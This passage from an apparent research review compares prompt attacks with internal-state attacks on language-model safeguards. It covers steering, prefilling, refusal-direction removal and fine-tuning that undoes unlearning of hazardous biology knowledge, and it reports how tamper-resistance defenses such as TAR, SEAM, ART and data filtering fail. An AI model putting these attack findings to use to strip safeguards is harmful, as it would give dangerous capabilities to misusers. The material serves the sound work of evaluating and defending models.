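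Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in an older model, Llama 2 7B. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, they applied an earlier form of the training and then removed the model's own refusal direction. The trained model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary version. The margins of error overlap, so the training gave no visible protection against this attack. The researchers think the training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which would make removing one of them more effective.

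Text attacks can still succeed against the trained model, even though forcing one word had a success rate of 0.0%. Using the StrongREJECT grader, Sheshadri and colleagues measured success rates of 6.8% for prefilling and 3.3% for an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. They suspect that the grader counted some failed attacks as successes, but they also found working prompts by hand.

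For the ordinary Llama 3 8B, the figure under prefilling was 48.8%. A tester who relied on steering alone would have seen 99% for one model and 91% for the other, and missed most of the difference between them. For these two models and these attacks, steering gave a conservative estimate, but it was too high to help much in judging which model was safer to offer through an API.

### The same behavior from a different state

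In places, Mishra and colleagues claim more than they have proved, as when they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their proof covers only internal states, and their many-shot and copying experiments show that different states can produce similar or identical output. They leave the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered state to future work.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how unnatural steering can be on two harmless tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They gave two models either correct examples or the same examples with the answers shuffled, and tried to undo the effect of the shuffling by steering. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two kinds of prompt in one model,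 and 26 times as long in the other. Vectors of natural size had little effect. The researchers picked cases where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. A prompt with correct examples produced the same behavior with a far smaller change at the steered layer. Prompts can therefore easily produce a behavior even when no prompt can come close to the steered state that also produces it.

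Akar's ETH Zürich thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), directly tests near matches. He searched for text that, when added to a request, brings a model's natural activations close to a steered state. When the target was steering toward answers in German, four small models given the added text answered 87% to 100% of 30 English requests in German. Steering itself succeeded on 90% in the one model where he measured it.

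Suppressing refusal was harder. Akar tested Gemma 2 2B on 22 harmful requests and judged the answers by refusal phrases and with a classifier trained to detect harmful content.

| Attack on Gemma 2 2B | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Text that imitates steering | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Prompt attack with no steered state as its target | 36.4% | 13.6% |

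The text reproduced the whole effect of steering when measured by refusal phrases, but about half of it when measured by the classifier (6 requests, compared with 11 for steering). The test also used a mild form of steering that acts only just before the answer begins, so the results do not show that text can imitate steering applied throughout an answer.

Coming close to the steered state was neither a reliable way to get harmful answers nor a necessary one. The search reduced the distance to its target about as well for refusal as for German, but it changed behavior much less for refusal. In another small model, Qwen3 1.7B, the ordinary prompt attack produced harmful answers to 50.0% of the requests and the imitation of steering to 40.9%. When Akar let the imitation search run twice as long, its rate rose to 54.5%, so the 40.9% figure had understated what text could do.

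In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) turned changes to a model's embeddings into readable text. This text got past refusals on 42% to 86% of requests in three older models, as judged by keywords. Internal attacks can therefore lead to working prompts, even if no prompt recreates the internal state exactly.

Akar's method of finding such text requires access to the weights, but using the text requires only a prompt. Someone attacking a model served through an API would have to find the text on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the target. This seldom worked in his refusal tests, where text he had fitted to Gemma 2 2B produced harmful answers to at most 10% of requests in two other Gemma models.

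## Experiments that run both kinds of attack on the same models

The steering studies compared a handful of attacks on a few small models. Che and colleagues proposed using internal-state attacks to warn of what untried prompts might do, and tested the idea with 11 attacks and 74 models.

### Models, attacks and scoring

All 74 models were derived from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. For the main experiment, the researchers trained eight copies of it to unlearn hazardous biology, using a different method for each. They saved each copy at eight evenly spaced points in training, which gave 64 models, and added one that another group had released.

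Gradient difference (GradDiff) makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text while keeping it good at predicting ordinary text. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to write as someone unfamiliar with the hazardous subject would. Four methods alter the activations that hazardous text produces. RMU (random misdirection for unlearning) perturbs them, RepNoise makes them resemble random noise, and representation rerouting (RR) turns them at right angles to their original direction. PB&J projects them to harm performance on the hazardous subject and little else. RMU+LAT combines RMU with latent adversarial training, and TAR is meant to make the model resist later fine-tuning.

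Five of the attacks change only the prompt. Two of these need the model's weights because they search for text using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the answer. A third builds its text from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In the fourth, another language model writes a passage and revises it based on how well it worked. A person wrote the fifth by hand.

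The other six attacks change the model's internal state. Two add an optimized vector, one to the embeddings and one to the activations of an early layer. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. The remaining three fine-tune the model. One trains it on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject. The other two train it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other by changing only a small add-on to them.

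The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public exam of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge that doesn't reveal it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's accuracy, not by the attack success rate defined earlier.

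A method that wrecked the whole model would also bring the exam score down to 25%. The researchers therefore gave each model an unlearning score:

score = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 0.25).

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on one that requires long written answers. The original model scores 0 by definition. A model that guesses on the biology exam and has lost nothing else scores 1. With RR, biology accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01, so the score is

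(0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96.

TAR lowered biology accuracy by 0.42 but also lowered general ability by 0.38, giving it a score of 0.09. The TAR model often struggled to write fluent text.

### Accuracy before and after the attacks

The table gives exam accuracy for the version of each model with the highest unlearning score.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal-state attack | Unlearning score |
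|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The best prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points. The best internal-state attack raised it by 31 to 47 points on every unlearned model except TAR, where the gain was 8. Each gradient search ran the model thousands of times, whereas the fine-tuning attacks took at most a few dozen training steps.

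Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps of fine-tuning, on 128 examples or fewer, are enough to undo current unlearning, though their appendix also lists longer attacks of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The most telling attack was the shortest, a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, which raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text can hardly teach a model the answers to a virology exam, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

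The methods also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. GradDiff had the lowest accuracy after the best prompt attack and the second highest after the best internal-state attack. RMU had the third highest accuracy after the best prompt attack, but the second lowest, above only TAR, after the best internal-state attack. A developer choosing a method for an API-served model could therefore pick a different one depending on which attack's results they used.

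The original model is an exception, scoring 0.75 under the best prompt attack and only 0.71 under the best internal-state attack. It had no unlearning to undo, so an attack could only improve its exam score. The researchers did not count it among the 65 unlearned models.

### Attacks that exceed prompts and attacks that predict them

An internal-state attack can be useful to a tester in two ways. It may give a conservative estimate, if it does at least as well as the best prompt attack. It may also predict which models do badly under prompt attacks, if the same models tend to do badly under both. An attack can do one without the other, as in this invented example of accuracy gains in percentage points.

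| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt attack | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| First internal-state attack | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Second internal-state attack | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first internal-state attack's results predict the prompt results perfectly when multiplied by 5/3, but on their own they always understate the danger. The second attack never understates it, but a tester couldn't use it to learn that model A is safer than model C.

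Che and colleagues compared the stronger of two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers with the strongest of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models, so its results rarely underestimated what the prompt attacks could do.

They then repeated the comparison with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the coauthors connected with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, leaving five exceptions, up from one in the first comparison. The private attack is the better test of the claim because it comes closer to an attack the tester has never seen.

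Among the other attacks, gains from pruning, fine-tuning on unrelated text and the two kinds of added vector all tended to rise and fall with gains from prompts. The correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and were clear only for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) recommended pruning as a stand-in for prompt attacks that a tester doesn't have, and fine-tuning for a cautious estimate.

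A possible reason is that pruning and training on encyclopedia articles disturb a model without targeting its safeguard. If such untargeted changes bring the knowledge back, the safeguard is fragile, and an unusual prompt may break it too. Fine-tuning on biology papers directly targets the suppressed subject and succeeds against both fragile and sturdier safeguards. When the researchers grouped the attacks by how similar their results were, pruning and unrelated fine-tuning were in the same group as the prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

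### How much the attacks have in common

Each of the 65 models has 11 results, one per attack. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of the results that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

Part of that figure comes from the prompt attacks. The correlations between their results ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the 11 columns contain much the same information. Correlations involving internal-state attacks were generally weaker and more varied. The first combination mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else.

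Saving copies of a model at different stages of unlearning could also produce correlations between attacks. An early copy retains most of the biology knowledge, so no attack can raise its score by much. A later copy has lost more, so every attack has more room to raise its score. The results of two otherwise unrelated attacks would then be correlated across the eight copies. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

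Copies from the same training run are not independent evidence either. The 65 models come from only eight methods, so 64 successes out of 65 are much weaker evidence than the same result on unrelated models would be. The researchers say that, for this reason, their *p*-values are not formal tests.

Their prediction experiment deals with the problem better. They fitted a formula that predicts how well the worst prompt attack on a model will succeed from the model's results under a few other attacks. To test the formula, they left out every model trained with one unlearning method, fitted it on the rest, and predicted the attack's success on the models they had left out. They repeated this for each method. A tester who receives a model with an unfamiliar safeguard is in a similar position.

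Predictions based on four prompt attacks correlated with actual results at *r* = 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the four could include internal-state attacks. The best sets usually mixed attacks of different kinds.

The gain is modest and applies only to the worst case. Adding internal-state attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks. Other prompt attacks already predicted it well, as expected given how similar their results were. Che and colleagues suspect that their test understates the value of internal-state attacks, because a new prompt attack would probably resemble the known ones less than those resemble each other. Their data are not enough to settle this, but internal-state attacks correlated more weakly with the institute's private attack, which suggests that they also predict less well when the prompts are unfamiliar.

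The prediction was weaker still on a different test. The institute has its own test of hazardous biology knowledge, and the models' scores on it correlated at 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers checked whether results from internal-state attacks on WMDP-Bio could predict the part of the institute's results that ordinary WMDP-Bio scores did not explain. Most could not, and pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text again did best. Testers therefore can't rely on results from a biology test to assess a model's knowledge of chemical weapons.

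### The same comparison on refusal

The second experiment tested refusal instead of unlearning. Che and colleagues took nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, including the original, and used the StrongREJECT grader to measure their compliance with harmful requests. Eight had some kind of refusal safeguard, and the ninth was a version trained to comply with everything.

Fine-tuning again did better than the best of the five prompt attacks on the eight models with safeguards. It did not do better on the ninth, which was trained to comply and, like the original model in the biology experiment, had no safeguard to remove. Three combinations of attack results accounted for 96% of the variation, but a high figure is easier to reach with only nine models.

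The researchers found no clear correlation between internal-state attacks and the five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Still, the comparison doesn't clearly support one half of the claim from the biology experiment, namely that some internal-state attacks predict the success of prompt attacks.

The result was different in a further test with a private prompt attack from the company Haize Labs, which works over several turns of conversation and adapts to what the model has said. Success under internal-state attacks correlated well with success under this attack but did not generally exceed it. The internal-state attacks used a single request and a single answer, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Persistent users who adapt their questions are a realistic threat for a provider, and fine-tuning predicted the danger from them without reliably giving a conservative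 estimate.

### Stronger prompt attacks on unlearned models

The small gains from prompts in the biology experiment could mean that prompts can't recover much of the knowledge, or that the researchers used weak prompts. The researchers tested only universal attacks, and they chose established methods without tailoring them to each safeguard. Testing only universal attacks limits prompts more than fine-tuning, since a person using an API can write a new prompt for each question.

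*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler prompts on models that Che and colleagues had released. The prompts reworded the exam questions, translated them, turned them into poems or conversations, or put irrelevant text in front of them. Almost none of this helped. The exception was a passage of unrelated Hindi text, which raised the ELM model's accuracy from 33% to 55%. The best of Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks had reached only 38%.

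Che and colleagues measured a different starting accuracy for ELM, 24% with no attack. The two groups may have used different saved copies of the model or scored the answers differently. But the Hindi text also raised accuracy in four ELM models that the method's developers released, which were built from different parent models. Their accuracy rose from 29–34% to 47–59%.

Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the right answer from the activations of one of these models. The classifiers did poorly when the model was given the plain question, but well when the Hindi text came before it. The prompt thus brought back an internal signal that unlearning had hidden, which is usually the aim of an internal-state attack. The same text did not have this effect on a model unlearned with RMU.

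The ELM result supports Che's method but counts against some of their figures. Their prompt attacks greatly underestimated what prompts could do to ELM, while the fine-tuning result of 71% is still higher than the new prompt result. The original prompt tests did correctly identify ELM as especially vulnerable to prompts, since it showed the largest gain from them. RR reached 66% under fine-tuning, only 5 points below ELM, but none of the new prompts helped much against it. Fine-tuning gave a safe upper estimate for both models but did not show how differently they would respond to a user's prompts.

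An earlier study, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller gap between prompts and internal-state attacks. The researchers used Zephyr 7B, another open-weight model, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. They tested the unlearning methods RMU and NPO, along with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. An established gradient search had failed against RMU in previous work, so they adapted it to how unlearning works, searching for text that keeps the model from recognizing the hazardous subject.

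| Attack on Zephyr 7B | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adapted prompt search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The prompt search recovered 24 points on RMU, three times the 8 points in Che's table, although the two groups used different parent models. On NPO it recovered more than removing directions or pruning did, and 1.4 points less than the fine-tuning attack. A tester who relied only on activation changes would have underestimated how vulnerable the NPO model was to prompts.

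More fine-tuning widened the gap again. Fine-tuning on ten examples of harmless biology brought NPO to 52.7%, and using 1,000 restored the original performance under all three safeguards. Whether an internal-state attack gives a conservative estimate can therefore depend on how much effort the tester puts into each kind of attack. Łucki and colleagues present their adapted attacks as the main difference between their work and Che's.

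Newer prompt attacks have reached still higher scores on some methods. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, using the adapted search and two attacks in which a language model refines the prompt. It did not include internal-state attacks. On Llama, where the original model scored 69%, the best prompt attack raised the score from 29% to 54% for NPO, from 27% to 62% for OrthoGrad, from 33% to 49% for ELM, and only from 25% to 28% for RMU.

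In that test, RMU resisted attack but also damaged the model's harmless knowledge. Accuracy on 100 harmless questions close to the hazardous subject fell from 100% to 26%, about what guessing would give. An attack can't recover much from a model that has lost its knowledge of the field. RMU on Zephyr kept more harmless knowledge and reached 36% under the best prompt attack. Łucki and colleagues had reported a much higher 53.9% for the same method and parent model, although Diamant and colleagues used the same search. The copies of the model may differ, or one group may have run the search more successfully.

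For the two methods that both studies tested on Llama, Che's fine-tuning results are still higher than those of the later attacks, at 71% against 49% for ELM and 57% against 28% for RMU. The comparison is rough because the studies used separate copies of the models. Still, the cautious estimates from fine-tuning have held up better against the later attacks than the original measurements of prompt success.

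### What a multiple-choice exam can measure

Some of the gains in these studies may have little to do with biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions and dropped every question that all three still answered correctly, which left 868 of the 1,273 questions.

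Every prompt result for the unlearned models in Che's table is below 46%. An attack could in principle produce those gains by making a model better at spotting likely answers, without recovering any of the unlearned knowledge. The internal-state results of 57% to 71% and the 55% that Jang and colleagues measured for ELM are harder to explain this way. TAR's rise to 36% is small enough that either explanation is possible.

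O'Brien and colleagues saw signs of such guessing when they ran both kinds of attack on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they had trained from scratch without most text on the hazardous subject. They tested the models on the reduced exam and on a version in which the software presents one answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to it, so the model can't compare the answers' length or style.

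Vectors added to the activations were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice exam but failed on the other version. The researchers suspect the vectors gave the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Che and colleagues used similar vectors and tested them only with multiple choice, so some of the correlation they found between vector attacks and prompt attacks could come from a shared effect on test-taking.

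After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, these models still fell short of a model trained on unfiltered text. This contrast supports the view that Che's fastest attacks recovered hidden knowledge, since a model that had never learned the material could not learn it in one step.

### Models and conditions outside the experiments

None of these five studies attacked a model with more than 8 billion weights. Larger models hold more knowledge and can follow more complicated prompts, which may or may not make prompt attacks as effective as fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues have since based harmful fine-tuning attacks on Che and colleagues' design and applied them to other open-weight models. This adds evidence about tampering but doesn't extend the comparison with prompt attacks. Che and colleagues warn that models from other families may behave differently.

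The experiments also had no external safeguards, so they match the conditions of an open-weight model better than those of an API. The figures for the best prompt attack in Che's table can be too low if the researchers missed better prompts. They can also be too high for a model served through an API, because its users would face external safeguards and could not run the gradient searches.

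## Tests of models hardened against tampering

TAR was the only unlearning method that largely withstood Che and colleagues' internal-state attacks, but it also removed much of its model's general ability. It is one of several attempts to build a safeguard that keeps working when the attacker has the weights. If one of them succeeded, a developer could publish a model's weights without giving people access to what the safeguard blocks.

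### How TAR and SEAM train a model

TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round they fine-tune a temporary copy as an attacker would, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that such an attack does less damage. For weights θ, the training minimizes

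λ₁ × (average of *L*(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × *R*(θ).

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after an attack. *L* is small if the attacked copy is still safe, and *R* is small if the original still treats harmless text as it did before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between *L* and *R*.

The choice of *L* mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded the model for predicting hazardous text badly after an attack, its predictions became very bad in the first few steps of the attack but soon recovered. Rewarding the model for uncertainty worked better. The attacked copy spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

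Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on a Llama 3 8B model protected with their safeguard, TAR. After the attacks, the model's accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for a model without the safeguard and 64.9% for one trained with RMU, an unlearning method. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. A version meant to protect refusal was less effective. Attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The threat model covered only fine-tuning, not prompt attacks.

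SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) describe in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker's training proceed but makes it ruin the model. Training lowers a model's error on some examples by moving the weights against the gradient, the direction in which that error rises fastest. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ᵦ the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM minimizes

*U*(θ) + α × *S*(θ) + β × cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ᵦ).

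The cosine is −1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the last term pushes them apart. *U* falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to undo the change. *S* is the model's error on examples of refusal, and α and β are constants.

Two weights are enough to show the trap. Suppose *g*ₕ is (1, 0) and *g*ᵦ is (−0.8, 0.6). An attacker who takes a step of length 0.1 against *g*ₕ changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). The error on harmful examples falls by about 0.1, as the attacker wants, but the error on harmless examples changes by about

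(−0.1) × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = +0.08.

After many such steps the model complies with harmful requests but can no longer write a useful answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with harmful examples from categories that SEAM's training had not covered. Under the most intense attack, the ordinary model's harmfulness score rose to 77.5% and its average on general tests stayed at 48.9%. SEAM's harmfulness score was 0%, and its general average fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. The mildest attack worked better against SEAM, leaving it with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general average of 49.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its general average exceeds 30%, so by that standard this attack narrowly succeeded.

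### Searching for the worst case

Developers choose which attacks to test their defenses against, and a defense that works at one training intensity may fail at another. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for the most effective settings for each attack. They ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one perturbs the embeddings as the model runs. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, and the researchers reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the settings that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%.

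Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Averaged over the models, the six harmful fine-tuning attacks scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The strongest trained the model to obey a particular kind of jailbreak, combining both kinds of attack, and scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. In a preliminary test, larger models were no more resistant to one type of harmful fine-tuning, which scored 0.93 on Llama 3 70B Instruct and 0.83 on the 8-billion-weight version.

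The embedding attack was comparatively weak on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Attacks that use internal access thus vary greatly in strength, and a tester who tried only the embedding attack would have seriously underestimated the danger from fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues ran no separate prompt attacks, so their results don't show whether a good prompt would also have been stronger than the embedding attack.

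Four of the five hardened models gave little or no protection against malicious fine-tuning. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, to about 0.76. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. But even before any attack, TAR scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Guessing would score 0.10, since each question has ten options.

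Part of the loss came from formatting, because the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model graded the full text instead, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the ordinary model's. A weaker model also tends to write vaguer and less convincing answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score even when it complies. TAR's lower worst-case score therefore reflects both some surviving refusal and some lost ability.

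Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *TamperTest* by measuring models throughout a fine-tuning attack. At regular intervals, they multiplied a safety score (the error rate on WMDP-Bio) by a capability score, then summed the products over the run. TAR ranked last of eleven models, averaging 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Its safety score means that it answered about 8% of questions correctly, while guessing would get 25%. The model must often have failed to choose any option, which counted as an error and so raised its safety score.

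Some defenses work against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster, another method for resisting fine-tuning, against a short attack that used mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every tuned defense. A defense like Booster may be useful to a provider that sells fine-tuning, because the provider can limit the length of training and screen the data, but someone with a copy of the weights faces neither restriction. Hossain said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that defenses do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe.

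### Attacks without any training

SEAM's defense works only if the attacker follows the gradient for harmful examples. Removing the refusal direction requires no gradient. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that they had trained with SEAM and TAR (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, 2026). On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 73% for SEAM, from 5% to 26% for TAR, and from 13% to 85% for the ordinary model.

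The attack did not make SEAM self-destruct. SEAM's accuracy on a general knowledge test was 63.0% before the attack removed the refusal direction and 61.5% after. TAR scored 47.4% on the same test before the attack, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

These success rates depend heavily on the number of tries. Kuo and colleagues used 96 versions of the attack, which differed in strength and in the layer they altered, and counted a request as a success if any version got a harmful answer. They also measured the rate with fewer versions, chosen either at random or because they had worked best on a separate set of requests.

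| Versions tried per request | SEAM, random | SEAM, chosen | TAR, random | TAR, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 58% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 39% | 72% | 19% | 21% |
| All 96 | 73% | 73% | 26% | 26% |

For SEAM, a single random version did barely better than no attack. But an attacker can test the versions once, keep the best and use it for every later request, so 58% is a fair estimate of how well one altered copy would do. The 73% figure applies to an attacker who sends each request to 96 altered copies and can recognize a good answer among the results.

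The best single version of the attack raised the success rate against TAR only from 5% to 6%. Nearly all of the rise to 26% came from trying many versions. Sending the plain request 96 times might also have produced part of that rise, but Kuo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The paper reports conflicting results for TAR on two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The full search has success rates of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench in the main table, but 68% and 77% in the tables on attack budget, although the search is the same according to a caption. The 33% is inconsistent with the budget tables, where five random versions already reach 52% on HarmBench. A request counts as a success if any version works, so trying more versions cannot lower the rate. TAR answered 29% of the HarmBench requests harmfully with no attack, so the attack added either 4 or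 48 percentage points.

The figures for BeaverTails agree at 26%, but they depend on the judge and the choice of requests. In a later experiment with a different judge and another part of BeaverTails, removing the refusal direction succeeded against TAR on 83% of requests and against SEAM on 98%, so this attack may defeat TAR much more often than 26% of the time.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found the same weakness in other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and a model with safety built into its original training. One attack removed refusal from the activations, and the other used only text, combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling. Both substantially increased harmful answers, so resistance to fine-tuning does not guarantee resistance even to text-only attacks.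 The paper recommends testing prompts, activations and weights separately before release.

### Training against direction removal

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is a common name for removing the refusal direction from the weights. During training, they simulate this attack at the layer where it most helps the model produce harmful answers, then adjust the weights so that the attacked model predicts such answers badly. They tested ART alone and on top of TAR, using the judge and requests from the later BeaverTails experiment.

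| Safeguard on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Success of fine-tuning | Success of direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART reduces the success of the attack it simulates but does nothing against fine-tuning. Adding TAR helps against fine-tuning, but direction removal still succeeds on two thirds of requests. The fine-tuning attack used mostly harmless data, so its 43% success rate is probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. In a small Gemma model, ART cut the success of direction removal from 93% to 49%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 0% to 11%.

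The TamperBench results fit this pattern. One of its hardened models, ReFAT, had also been trained against simulated removal of the refusal direction. After malicious fine-tuning, it refused about as rarely as the ordinary model.

SEAM's result in the table is far worse than its developers, Wang and colleagues, reported. When they mixed harmful data into a harmless set, the harmfulness score of their SEAM model never exceeded 9.5%, while the ordinary model's reached 76.6%. Kuo and colleagues used different parent models, judges and data. They also trained their own SEAM models, which may have been weaker than the originals.

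Another defense plants a false signal in the activations so that the attacker finds and removes the wrong direction. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that attackers who estimated the direction again after meeting this defense still succeeded on 65% of requests.

### Filtering the training data

These defenses of refusal all leave harmful knowledge in the model, where a later attack may reach it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. For *Deep Ignorance*, they instead kept text on hazardous biology out of the training data.

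O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This excluded 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller set for the final phase. A milder version applied a classifier to the flagged documents for the final phase and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

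Fine-tuning on harmless text had undone much of the unlearning in Che and colleagues' experiments, but it did not improve the filtered models' exam results, presumably because they had little hidden knowledge to recover. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering also gave some protection against prompts found by gradient search and prompts that included sample questions with answers.

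In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, noting that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The attack text was also equal to only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models originally. They think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power, since creating the WMDP exams and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000. Creating truly dangerous material would require more expertise, but nobody has measured how much such material an attacker needs.

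Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract, so a user could also supply missing facts by connecting such a model to a search engine. Adding representation rerouting, the method that turns hazardous activations away from their original direction, made the models bad at using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses held up when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then asked it questions with the abstract attached.

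Filtering training data also seems to work better at keeping a model from learning facts than from acquiring harmful inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a technical procedure depends on precise facts from a few documents, whereas a model needs no such facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Their own evidence comes from one subject area and from fairly small models that were not trained as chat assistants. TamperBench tested only defenses that rely on refusal, so its results neither support nor contradict theirs.

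Developers have to filter before training, which makes the method useless for a model that already exists.

### Decoy answers

Russinovich assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusal behavior and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. His training method simulates the removal and teaches the altered model to write a fluent procedure with one critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of two steps. It also teaches the unaltered model to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer harmless ones as before.

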